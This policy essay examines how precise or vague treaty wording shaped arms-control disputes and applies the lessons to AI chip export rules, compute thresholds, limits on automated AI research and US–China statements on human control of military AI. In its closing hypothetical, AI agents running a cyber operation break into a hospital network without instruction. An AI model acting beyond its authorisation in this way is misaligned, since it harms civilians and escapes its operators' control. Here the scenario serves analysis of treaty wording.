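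Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted anywhere. American analysts answered that it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars and faced a direction much better suited to missile warning than to satellite tracking. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the radar's purpose, but also to some extent about the treaty's wording. Nitze's memorandum notes that the exception for space tracking was unconditional, so the American charge depended on reading that exception in light of the whole treaty. Nitze warned that Washington would weaken this charge if it read other sentences of the treaty in isolation to justify testing space lasers.

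Moscow also accused the United States of violating the treaty with its early-warning radars in Greenland and England, which were not on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising radars that existed before the treaty. In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar building at Krasnoyarsk, but they could not tell from a tour what its planners had intended. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed the American delegation at the treaty's third review to seek the radar's dismantlement.

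In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. The admission followed years of political change under Mikhail Gorbachev rather than a new legal argument or a better photograph.

The superpowers concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 while the long dispute over Krasnoyarsk was still unresolved. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite this to argue against the common view that a state must answer for old violations before its rival negotiates with it again.

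### A missile on the wrong side of 500 kilometres

The INF Treaty's missile ban was among the most precise clauses in arms control. The treaty prohibited all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design before its fuel ran out.

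In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia first said it did not know which missile the United States meant, and then said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. American officials said that Russia had tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres and from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty permitted long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Each series of tests could therefore look legal to an observer who did not know that both series used the same missile.

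The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its text provided. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube, but American and other NATO officials stayed away because they could not tell from a stationary tube how far the missile flew. The NATO allies had already endorsed the American charge, and the United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, is far beyond the range Russia had claimed.

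The treaty's exact wording kept the main accusation simple, since a range of 1,200 kilometres breaks the limit on any reading. Russia still made countercharges based on less clear parts of the treaty. It argued that American armed drones met the definition of a cruise missile because they were unmanned and used wings to stay in the air, and that launchers for defensive interceptors in Romania could fire forbidden cruise missiles. The United States rejected both claims.

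### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The omission matters because weapons scientists can do very small experiments. In a subcritical experiment, they compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear test, such a reaction does begin, but it may release less energy than the surrounding explosives.

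During the negotiations the nuclear powers considered allowing small explosions but disagreed widely on how small. They settled on allowing none, which became known as the zero-yield standard. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* cites American fact sheets according to which the negotiators agreed that the ban covered any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) also concludes that hydronuclear tests would violate the ban. Russia has taken the same position in public, and in 2000 a foreign ministry official told its parliament that such tests would directly contradict the treaty.

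Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests. Its charges against China were weaker at first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in August 2019 the State Department thought China had "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons, but did not find a violation. The department's annual report in April 2025 repeated the charge against Russia. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the report did not mention any nuclear explosion in China.

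The charge against China became much more specific on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said it had hidden its explosions by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, where much of the energy raises the pressure of the gas and less of it shakes the surrounding rock.

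Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.76 from near China's Lop Nur test site. This would correspond to a yield of about 10 tons if the bomb had been in close contact with hard rock. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) cites research suggesting that conducting a small test in a cavity can reduce its signal by a factor of up to 70, so the signal could have come from a test of up to 700 tons. It could also have come from something other than a nuclear explosion. The treaty's monitoring organisation found two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not identify their cause because they were too weak. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more.

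Ford finds the charge highly credible, partly because officials seemed to know about Chinese preparations from secret intelligence. He is well informed because he once held DiNanno's post, but he also helped make the earlier accusations and favours small American tests in response. According to Space War, China called the allegations "outright lies" and accused Washington of seeking a pretext to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in August Russia and China were still denying any tests. In October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment intended to make such tests easier to recognise.

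The missing definition matters less in this dispute than it seems to. A nuclear blast of hundreds of tons would violate the treaty under any definition. A definition could matter more in the Russian case, where the alleged yields are tiny, but Russia denies the tests instead of claiming a right to conduct them. The major powers still do not seem to agree fully on the standard. Ford quotes an American intelligence chief as saying that China and Russia weakened a joint text that would have affirmed a "uniform understanding" of it. But even a signed definition would not show what happened at Lop Nur. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* explains that very small tests can be hard to detect without short-notice inspections, which will be available only once the treaty enters into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its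 ratification in 2023.

### Why vague clauses would attract disputes anyway

| Clause | Main matter in dispute | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" ICBMs (SALT I) | meaning | SALT II drew the line at the SS-19 |
| "Tested in an ABM mode" (ABM Treaty) | meaning, and the purpose of a radar | the activity stopped, and the commission clarified the phrase in 1978 and 1985 |
| Ban on mobile and space-based defences (ABM Treaty) | meaning | Washington kept to the narrow reading in practice and formally readopted it in 1993 |
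| 150-kiloton limit (Threshold Test Ban) | measurement | the 1990 protocol allowed measurements at the test site |
| Location of early-warning radars (ABM Treaty) | facts, especially the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| Range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres (INF Treaty) | facts | the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| "Nuclear explosion" (Comprehensive Test Ban) | facts and measurement, with some doubt about meaning | unresolved |

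The vague clauses in the table caused disputes about meaning, but precise wording might not have prevented them. Negotiators tend to leave a term vague when they already disagree about the activity it covers, so the clause would probably attract disputes however they worded it. Social scientists call this a selection problem, and Linos and Pegram chose the Paris Principles to avoid a similar one.

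The clearest example is the word "heavy." The Heritage study argued that the gaps in SALT I were deliberate, because they matched the missiles that the Soviet Union was developing or about to test. If that is right, the Soviet Union would not have agreed to the American definition in 1972. The Americans could have signed without any limit on converting launchers, refused to sign, or accepted a threshold high enough that the SS-19 would not count as heavy. They accepted such a threshold in 1979.

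Negotiators also find it easiest to set exact limits on things that both sides can count from space, such as silos and submarines. A simple comparison of vague and precise clauses would therefore overstate how much precise wording reduces disputes, since good satellites account for some of the difference.

One way to reduce the problem is to follow a single activity before and after the parties sharpened the rule. SALT II let each side encode the radio data from its missile tests, except when this would impede verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encoding too much, and Moscow disagreed about what verification required. The 1991 START treaty replaced the clause with a nearly complete ban on encoding and required the parties to exchange recordings, which removed most of the grounds for that dispute. Defining "heavy" and "tested in an ABM mode" also left less to dispute.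 But relations had improved greatly by 1991, and rivals usually sharpen a clause when they have become willing to agree on it, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of better relations.

More precise wording sometimes only changed what the two sides argued about. SALT II allowed each country one new type of light ICBM, defined as one that differed from existing missiles by more than 5% in measures such as length, diameter and throw-weight. When the Soviet Union tested the SS-25, it called the missile a modernised SS-13. The United States replied that the difference in throw-weight was more than 5%, and the two governments then argued about how to calculate the SS-13's throw-weight.

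The record does support the narrower claim that precision determines whether new evidence can end a dispute. A cable beside a Soviet bomb could show whether the yield was above 150 kilotons, and a long enough flight by the 9M729 could prove that it broke the INF Treaty. No measurement could have shown that the SS-19 was a heavy missile, because the two sides had no common definition of one. Even with a precise definition, governments still have to get the evidence and be willing to act on it. The INF Treaty's compliance commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the 9M729, but the meetings achieved nothing because Russia did not admit the missile's range and had no duty to let anyone test it.

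## Whether precise limits on AI survive changes in the technology

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests never went out of date, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. Critics of precision doubt that a number can work as well for AI. They expect engineers to design products just under any exact limit, and they expect better methods to make whatever the limit allows steadily more powerful.

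### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. One was a processing performance of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The other, as the law firm Covington (2022) explained, was a connection to other chips that could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so officials expected a slower connection to make a chip much less useful.

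Nvidia's A100 chip barely reached both thresholds, with a performance score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 GB/s. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which performed the same but had a connection speed of 400 GB/s. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the government's "clear test". The H800, a version of the newer H100, also stayed under the connection limit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives its connection speed as 400 GB/s, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 GB/s.

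A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the rules could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It also acknowledged that there were several ways to calculate the performance figure, so the number had been less exact than it looked. CSIS adds that a manufacturer could easily cheat the connection test by understating a chip's speed or selling a chip whose speed the buyer could change later.

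The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't replace each restricted chip with several smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) said the density test would "preempt future workarounds". For chips just below the licence thresholds, the rule required exporters to notify the government and wait up to 25 days for a decision. The month after the rule was released, Nvidia announced the H20, a chip designed to comply with it.

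| Rule | Data-centre chips it covered | Chip that escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | performance of at least 4,800 and a connection of at least 600 GB/s | A800: connection of 400 GB/s |
| October 2023, licence | performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | H20: performance of 2,368, density of 2.9 |
| October 2023, notification | performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | H20: the same |

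TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by eight bits per operation gives a performance score of 2,368, about 1% below the notification threshold. To make the H20, Nvidia reduced the number of working cores in an H100. This lowered the chip's performance but not its size, so its performance density also fell.

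The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. A chip that runs a finished model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and analysts at SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new versions for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The rule measured processing performance, which mattered most for training models, but not memory speed, which mattered for running them. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of the fast memory itself.

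In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against such designs. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could use it for AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 did not need a licence until April 2025, about 17 months after Nvidia announced it. That August, the government approved sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds.

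Chip thresholds also don't stop a Chinese company from renting restricted chips in another country. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned about this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. It acted on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so it combines a limit on quantity with an exception based on purpose. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect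 on 19 November. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres serving companies from the listed countries must also identify their end users.

### Revising a limit alone and revising it with a rival

The chip rules confirm that companies will design products to fit an exact limit. They also show that a government can keep revising one, since the United States changed its rules every year from 2023 to 2026. But it didn't need consent from China or from Nvidia, which had to obey as an American company. If the 2023 rule had needed Nvidia's consent, the A800 might still be on sale. In an agreement between the United States and China, a country that had found a gap would have to consent to closing it.

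A government that can tighten a limit alone can also loosen it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 for China. The bureau now considers applications case by case for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, notes that the H200's performance is almost ten times the lowest export-control threshold of 1,600. The new performance limit is just above that of AMD's MI325X, whose published specifications imply a performance of about 20,900. SALT II's negotiators similarly set their limit for heavy missiles to fit an existing weapon.

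The January rule does address the complaint that manufacturers can misstate a chip's speed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. Two rivals could require the same testing for chips they sell each other, but not for chips each makes at home.

Designing to the limit would also be less objectionable under an agreement. American officials used the thresholds as a proxy for a capability they wanted to deny China, so they regarded the A800 as a way around the rule. A state that stays just below a limit it negotiated is doing what it promised, so its rival can complain that the limit was badly chosen but cannot claim to have been cheated.

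The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American controls have blocked progress towards international rules on AI safety, which could not work without China. If so, limits that the United States can easily change on its own have held back the agreement that a shared limit would need. The essay also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the controls failed to stop China from building advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted.

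### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

Governments also use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law passed that September uses the same threshold. All three measures impose duties on developers without forbidding the training.

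A forbidding version would not stop AI from improving. Finke points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use would leave them free to find better data and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast algorithms had improved between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, then after *t* months a cap of *C* FLOP allows a model that would originally have needed

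*C* × 2<sup>*t*/8</sup> FLOP.

After 20 months, the time it took to add the Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules, the cap would allow the equivalent of 5.7 times as much compute as at the start. After three years it would allow about 23 times as much, and a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> to have its original effect.

The parties might not agree on how far to lower the cap. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of between 5 and 14 months. If it is 5 months, the cap would have to fall to about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after three years, but if it is 14 months, the cap would only have to fall to 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Two honest delegations could therefore propose new caps that differed by a factor of 25. The parties could avoid this argument by writing a schedule of reductions into the original text, but they might choose the wrong rate.

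A low cap on computing power may stay effective longer than a high one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency came from a few changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models benefited far less. This favours strict limits like those in the 2025 draft treaty, but it does not help negotiators who want a cap near what the leading companies already use.

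DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable model could fall well below the legal thresholds for training compute. It used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which was 40% of the European threshold and 4% of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 had answered 79.8% of the questions correctly on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, scored 79.2%. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

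Most of R1's mathematical skill came from a small amount of extra training at the end. DeepSeek's researchers, who described the method in *Nature* in September 2025, had a finished language model practise on problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. In an experimental version, this raised the score on the same contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million needed for the original model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company could give someone else's model this kind of training and stay far below that threshold.

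A developer can also get more from a model by letting it work longer on each question. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them at one setting and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing on each puzzle. Training compute was the same in both cases, so a limit on training would have applied equally to both.

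Compute still matters a great deal. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model in 2026 to more compute and organisational investment. A cap on training compute would therefore hold back the leading developer, though the models it allows would keep improving. But a newer model no longer necessarily has a larger training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, because it had found that additional training at the end of the process gave a better return.

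A threshold can also become too broad. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a level only the most advanced models had reached when European legislators were choosing the threshold. The AI Act allows for both kinds of error. The Commission can change the threshold or apply the same rules to a dangerous model that falls below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless. This works because developers in Europe have to accept the Commission's authority, but two rival powers have no equivalent body whose decisions they both must accept.

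An American rule from January 2025 included a threshold that would rise without a new decision by regulators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* restricted exports of the unpublished weights, or internal numbers, of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights anyone could download, so the threshold would have risen as public models improved. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Such a threshold would suit a ban on spreading dangerous models better than a ban on building them, because a party could raise the threshold for itself by publishing a stronger model.

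### Two readings of automated AI research

Finke observes that conditions capturing the real danger are generally harder to verify. Better algorithms would make a compute cap obsolete but not a ban on automated AI research, though events in the autumn of 2026 show how hard such a ban would be to apply.

In October Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But in an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind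 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Suppose the United States and China had already banned AI systems from designing and building their successors "with little or no human work". An American official could say that Google was complying, accurately quoting the company that people took part in nearly nine out of ten code changes. A Chinese official could answer, also quoting Google accurately, that AI wrote most of the code and that the head of the laboratory credited AI with much of the progress.

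The 88% figure is not enough to show whether "little" human work remains, because it counts a brief instruction the same as a week of programming. For example, 100 code changes might once have taken engineers five hours each, or 500 hours in all. If AI now makes 12 of them unaided and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each of the other 88, people still contribute to 88% of the changes, but their work has fallen from 500 hours to 22, a drop of 96%. Whether that is "little" human work depends on if an observer counts changes or hours.

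Google could automate most of its programming, and someone who measured the pace of its research might see hardly any sign of it. Suppose programming took 40% of the time in a research project, and choosing ideas and waiting for experiments took the rest. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before, so it runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Instant programming would raise that to only about 1.7.

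The two sides could have the same disagreement about outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on 20 November 2026. It found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and were improving on work that is hard to score. The Chinese official could cite this as evidence that AI can do the research. The American could reply that the ban concerns what a laboratory lets a model do, which a test of the model's abilities does not show.

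### Measurable stand-ins

Negotiators could replace the phrase with something they can count. Developers and evaluators have already suggested several measures, mostly for their own purposes.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes made without a person | about 12% at Google DeepMind | the laboratory does the counting |
| Length of task a model can complete | up to 27 hours for public models, in METR's tests | outsiders cannot test a secret model |
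| Speed of progress | OpenAI's 2025 framework: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | visible only afterwards |
| Speed of progress | Anthropic's 2024 policy: two years of earlier progress in one | depends on how one measures progress |

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A treaty could forbid any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. But METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate a model at 27 hours would reach 40 in about two months. The parties would also have to agree on the tasks and the required success rate. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon would be shorter if METR required a model to succeed 80% of the time.

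Measures of speed come closest to what the rivals fear, but Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds. A laboratory progressing three times as fast as before would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last for several months. If inspectors needed four months to confirm a fivefold acceleration, the laboratory would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months.

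The quicker measures might work better as a reason to inspect a laboratory than as proof of a violation. For example, if more than a quarter of a laboratory's code changes involved no person, the other side could ask to see how it was using AI. The notification band in the 2023 chip rule had a similar purpose, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that band too. A laboratory could similarly stay below the one-quarter threshold by having an engineer add a sentence of instructions to every change.

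## How United States–China understandings on AI are worded, and whether breadth should come first

The United States and China have not agreed on any measure of automated AI research, or on any other numerical limit on AI. Four meetings between their leaders, held from November 2024 to November 2026, produced a handful of broad statements. The two governments described some of the outcomes differently, and the evidence for the one that comes closest to restricting an activity is an American official's account.

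### What each government reported

After President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same commitment. This is the most exact of the four statements, because it names one weapon and one decision. It also required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

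The Lima wording does not cover the information that leads to the decision. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the US government had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Under the Lima text, a leader could order a launch based on an AI system's warning that nobody had checked.

The next statement followed President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. This agreement did not restrict any activity. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House's account of the visit dealt mainly with economic ties.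 The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed on keeping nuclear weapons from Iran and removing them from North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's eight-point list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes the dialogue and the channel, but it uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and does not mention an agreement on a new name.

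The difference in names could matter because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A channel for "SI incidents" might cover no system in use today under the researchers' definition, but could cover a faulty chatbot under the White House's. The Chinese list avoids this ambiguity, though it does not define an incident either.

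The accounts differ most over the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. They report no agreement about military decisions, and the Chinese words for "super intelligence" appear only in their summary of Trump's remarks. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

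The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | the same |
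| Beijing, May 2026 | mainly economic ties | a dialogue between the governments on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, without mention of military decisions |

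China's silence about military decisions does not show that Bessent was wrong, since Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to publish. But a spoken agreement is weaker than the non-binding texts the International Law Commission has been studying, because the Commission's provisional definition covers only written agreements. Unless the two governments hold a written version, a later dispute would begin over what the leaders said.

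### The dialogue and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as upcoming on 17 November, and neither the Chinese report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's account of the meeting mentions a session. Officials had held at least one earlier round, as a Chinese state radio report, 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), describes a first conversation on AI within the trade talks shortly before Xi's trip to Washington.

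Bessent had set out his plans for the dialogue on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The public statements do not specify what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

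The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. "Could create a risk" is vague, but a possible detonation is specific enough that an officer on duty could tell when to notify the other country. An AI equivalent might name an AI agent that breaks into another country's networks without its operator's permission, or the theft of an advanced model's weights.

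Vagueness does less damage in a duty to warn than in a ban, because a government that is unsure whether an event is serious can report it anyway, and an unnecessary report causes little more than embarrassment. The danger is that a government will fail to report an event. Suppose a Chinese AI agent damages an American hospital's computers and Beijing, judging the event minor, says nothing. American investigators who trace the agent may take the silence as evidence that Beijing ordered the attack. A short list of events that governments must always report would reduce this danger, and they could still report others.

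### Bessent's three versions

Bessent described the military understanding in three ways in one interview, and the versions do not restrict the same conduct.

| Bessent's words | Conduct it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | every military decision by AI, however small | some human involvement |
| AI should not "be autonomous for major military actions" | major actions only | that the AI not act autonomously |
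| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | the launch of a major operation | some human involvement at the start |

The first version covers the most conduct and the third covers the least, because the third does not deal with what AI does after the launch. Each contains vague terms, and the phrase "any military decisions that SI makes" is also odd. If the AI makes the decision, the human presumably has a smaller role, such as watching or being able to object. If the human makes it on the AI's advice, the phrase may not apply.

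"Involved" is also weaker than the words the two governments used elsewhere. A clerk who forwards an order is involved in it but does not control it. Xi spoke of human control, and ten days earlier Bessent had spoken of human judgement in command. In a joint text in both languages, the two governments would have to choose between *canyu* (to take part) and *kongzhi* (to control). If the English text had the first meaning and the Chinese text the second, they would repeat the mismatch over "acknowledge" in their communiqués on Taiwan.

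### An officer with a list of targets

Suppose an AI system proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve or reject each of them, which leaves one minute per target. If 60 of the proposals are mistakes and the officer catches one in five of those, 48 mistaken strikes will go ahead with the officer's approval. Spending 20 minutes on each target would take 200 hours, or 20 officers working the same shift.

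Something like this may already have happened. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

The officer with the 600 targets is "involved" in any ordinary sense of the word, so the army complies with all three of Bessent's versions. The army could also argue that AI makes no military decision because the system only recommends targets. The word "major" is also ambiguous, because the wording does not specify whether to judge attacks separately or together. An attack on one building may not be a major military action, but 600 such attacks probably are. A government accused over one strike can therefore argue that it was small, while its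 rival cites the whole campaign.

A human signature offers some protection because the officer can refuse to sign, and a court martial can ask why the officer didn't. But critics of such lists fear approval without time to think, which neither "involved" nor "autonomous" covers.

### Missile defence on automatic

A missile that skims the sea at one kilometre per second may appear on a ship's radar only 25 kilometres away, leaving the crew 25 seconds. Warships therefore carry automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx. Once a sailor switches on the automatic mode, these guns can find, track and shoot at a missile without an order for each shot. Chinese warships carry similar guns.

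If "involved" means approving each shot, both navies would have to give up their last defence or break the understanding. Neither will want that reading, so both will probably say that switching on the system is enough. But this looser reading would also cover attacks. An officer could switch on a swarm of armed drones and count as "involved" in whatever they destroy days later.

The guns also raise the question of what "SI" covers. Phalanx entered service in 1980 and follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. A newer system might use machine learning to tell a missile from an airliner. The two look the same from another ship, and a government could call either one ordinary automation.

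Missile defence is harder to treat as minor when the interceptors are in space. Those planned for Golden Dome would usually have three to five minutes to hit a missile, while its engines were still burning. If an interceptor launched automatically at a rocket that turned out to be carrying a satellite, Beijing would surely describe the launch as a major military action started by a machine.

Having a human in charge does not prevent such mistakes. In July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* approved firing two missiles at an Iranian airliner that his crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. All 290 people on board died.

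### A cyber operation run by agents

In the last case, a commander approves an operation to get inside a rival's electricity network and leaves the work to a team of AI agents. Over three weeks the agents choose which computers to break into, write the programs they need and hide code that could later cut off the power. They also enter a hospital's network, which nobody told them to do.

A human launched the operation, so it complies with Bessent's third version. Its compliance with his first version depends on whether each break-in counts as a separate "decision". If so, the agents made thousands of decisions without anyone's involvement. The operation may not count as "major" either, since it has not cut any power, but the government whose network is full of hidden code is unlikely to accept that.

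"Military" may be the weakest word here. Intelligence agencies and private contractors carry out many cyber operations, and a government could say that an understanding about military decisions does not bind them. American officials have accused Chinese state hackers of planting code in American infrastructure for use in a future war, which Beijing denies. If civilian spies plant the code but soldiers would order its use, the wording does not settle when the operation becomes military.

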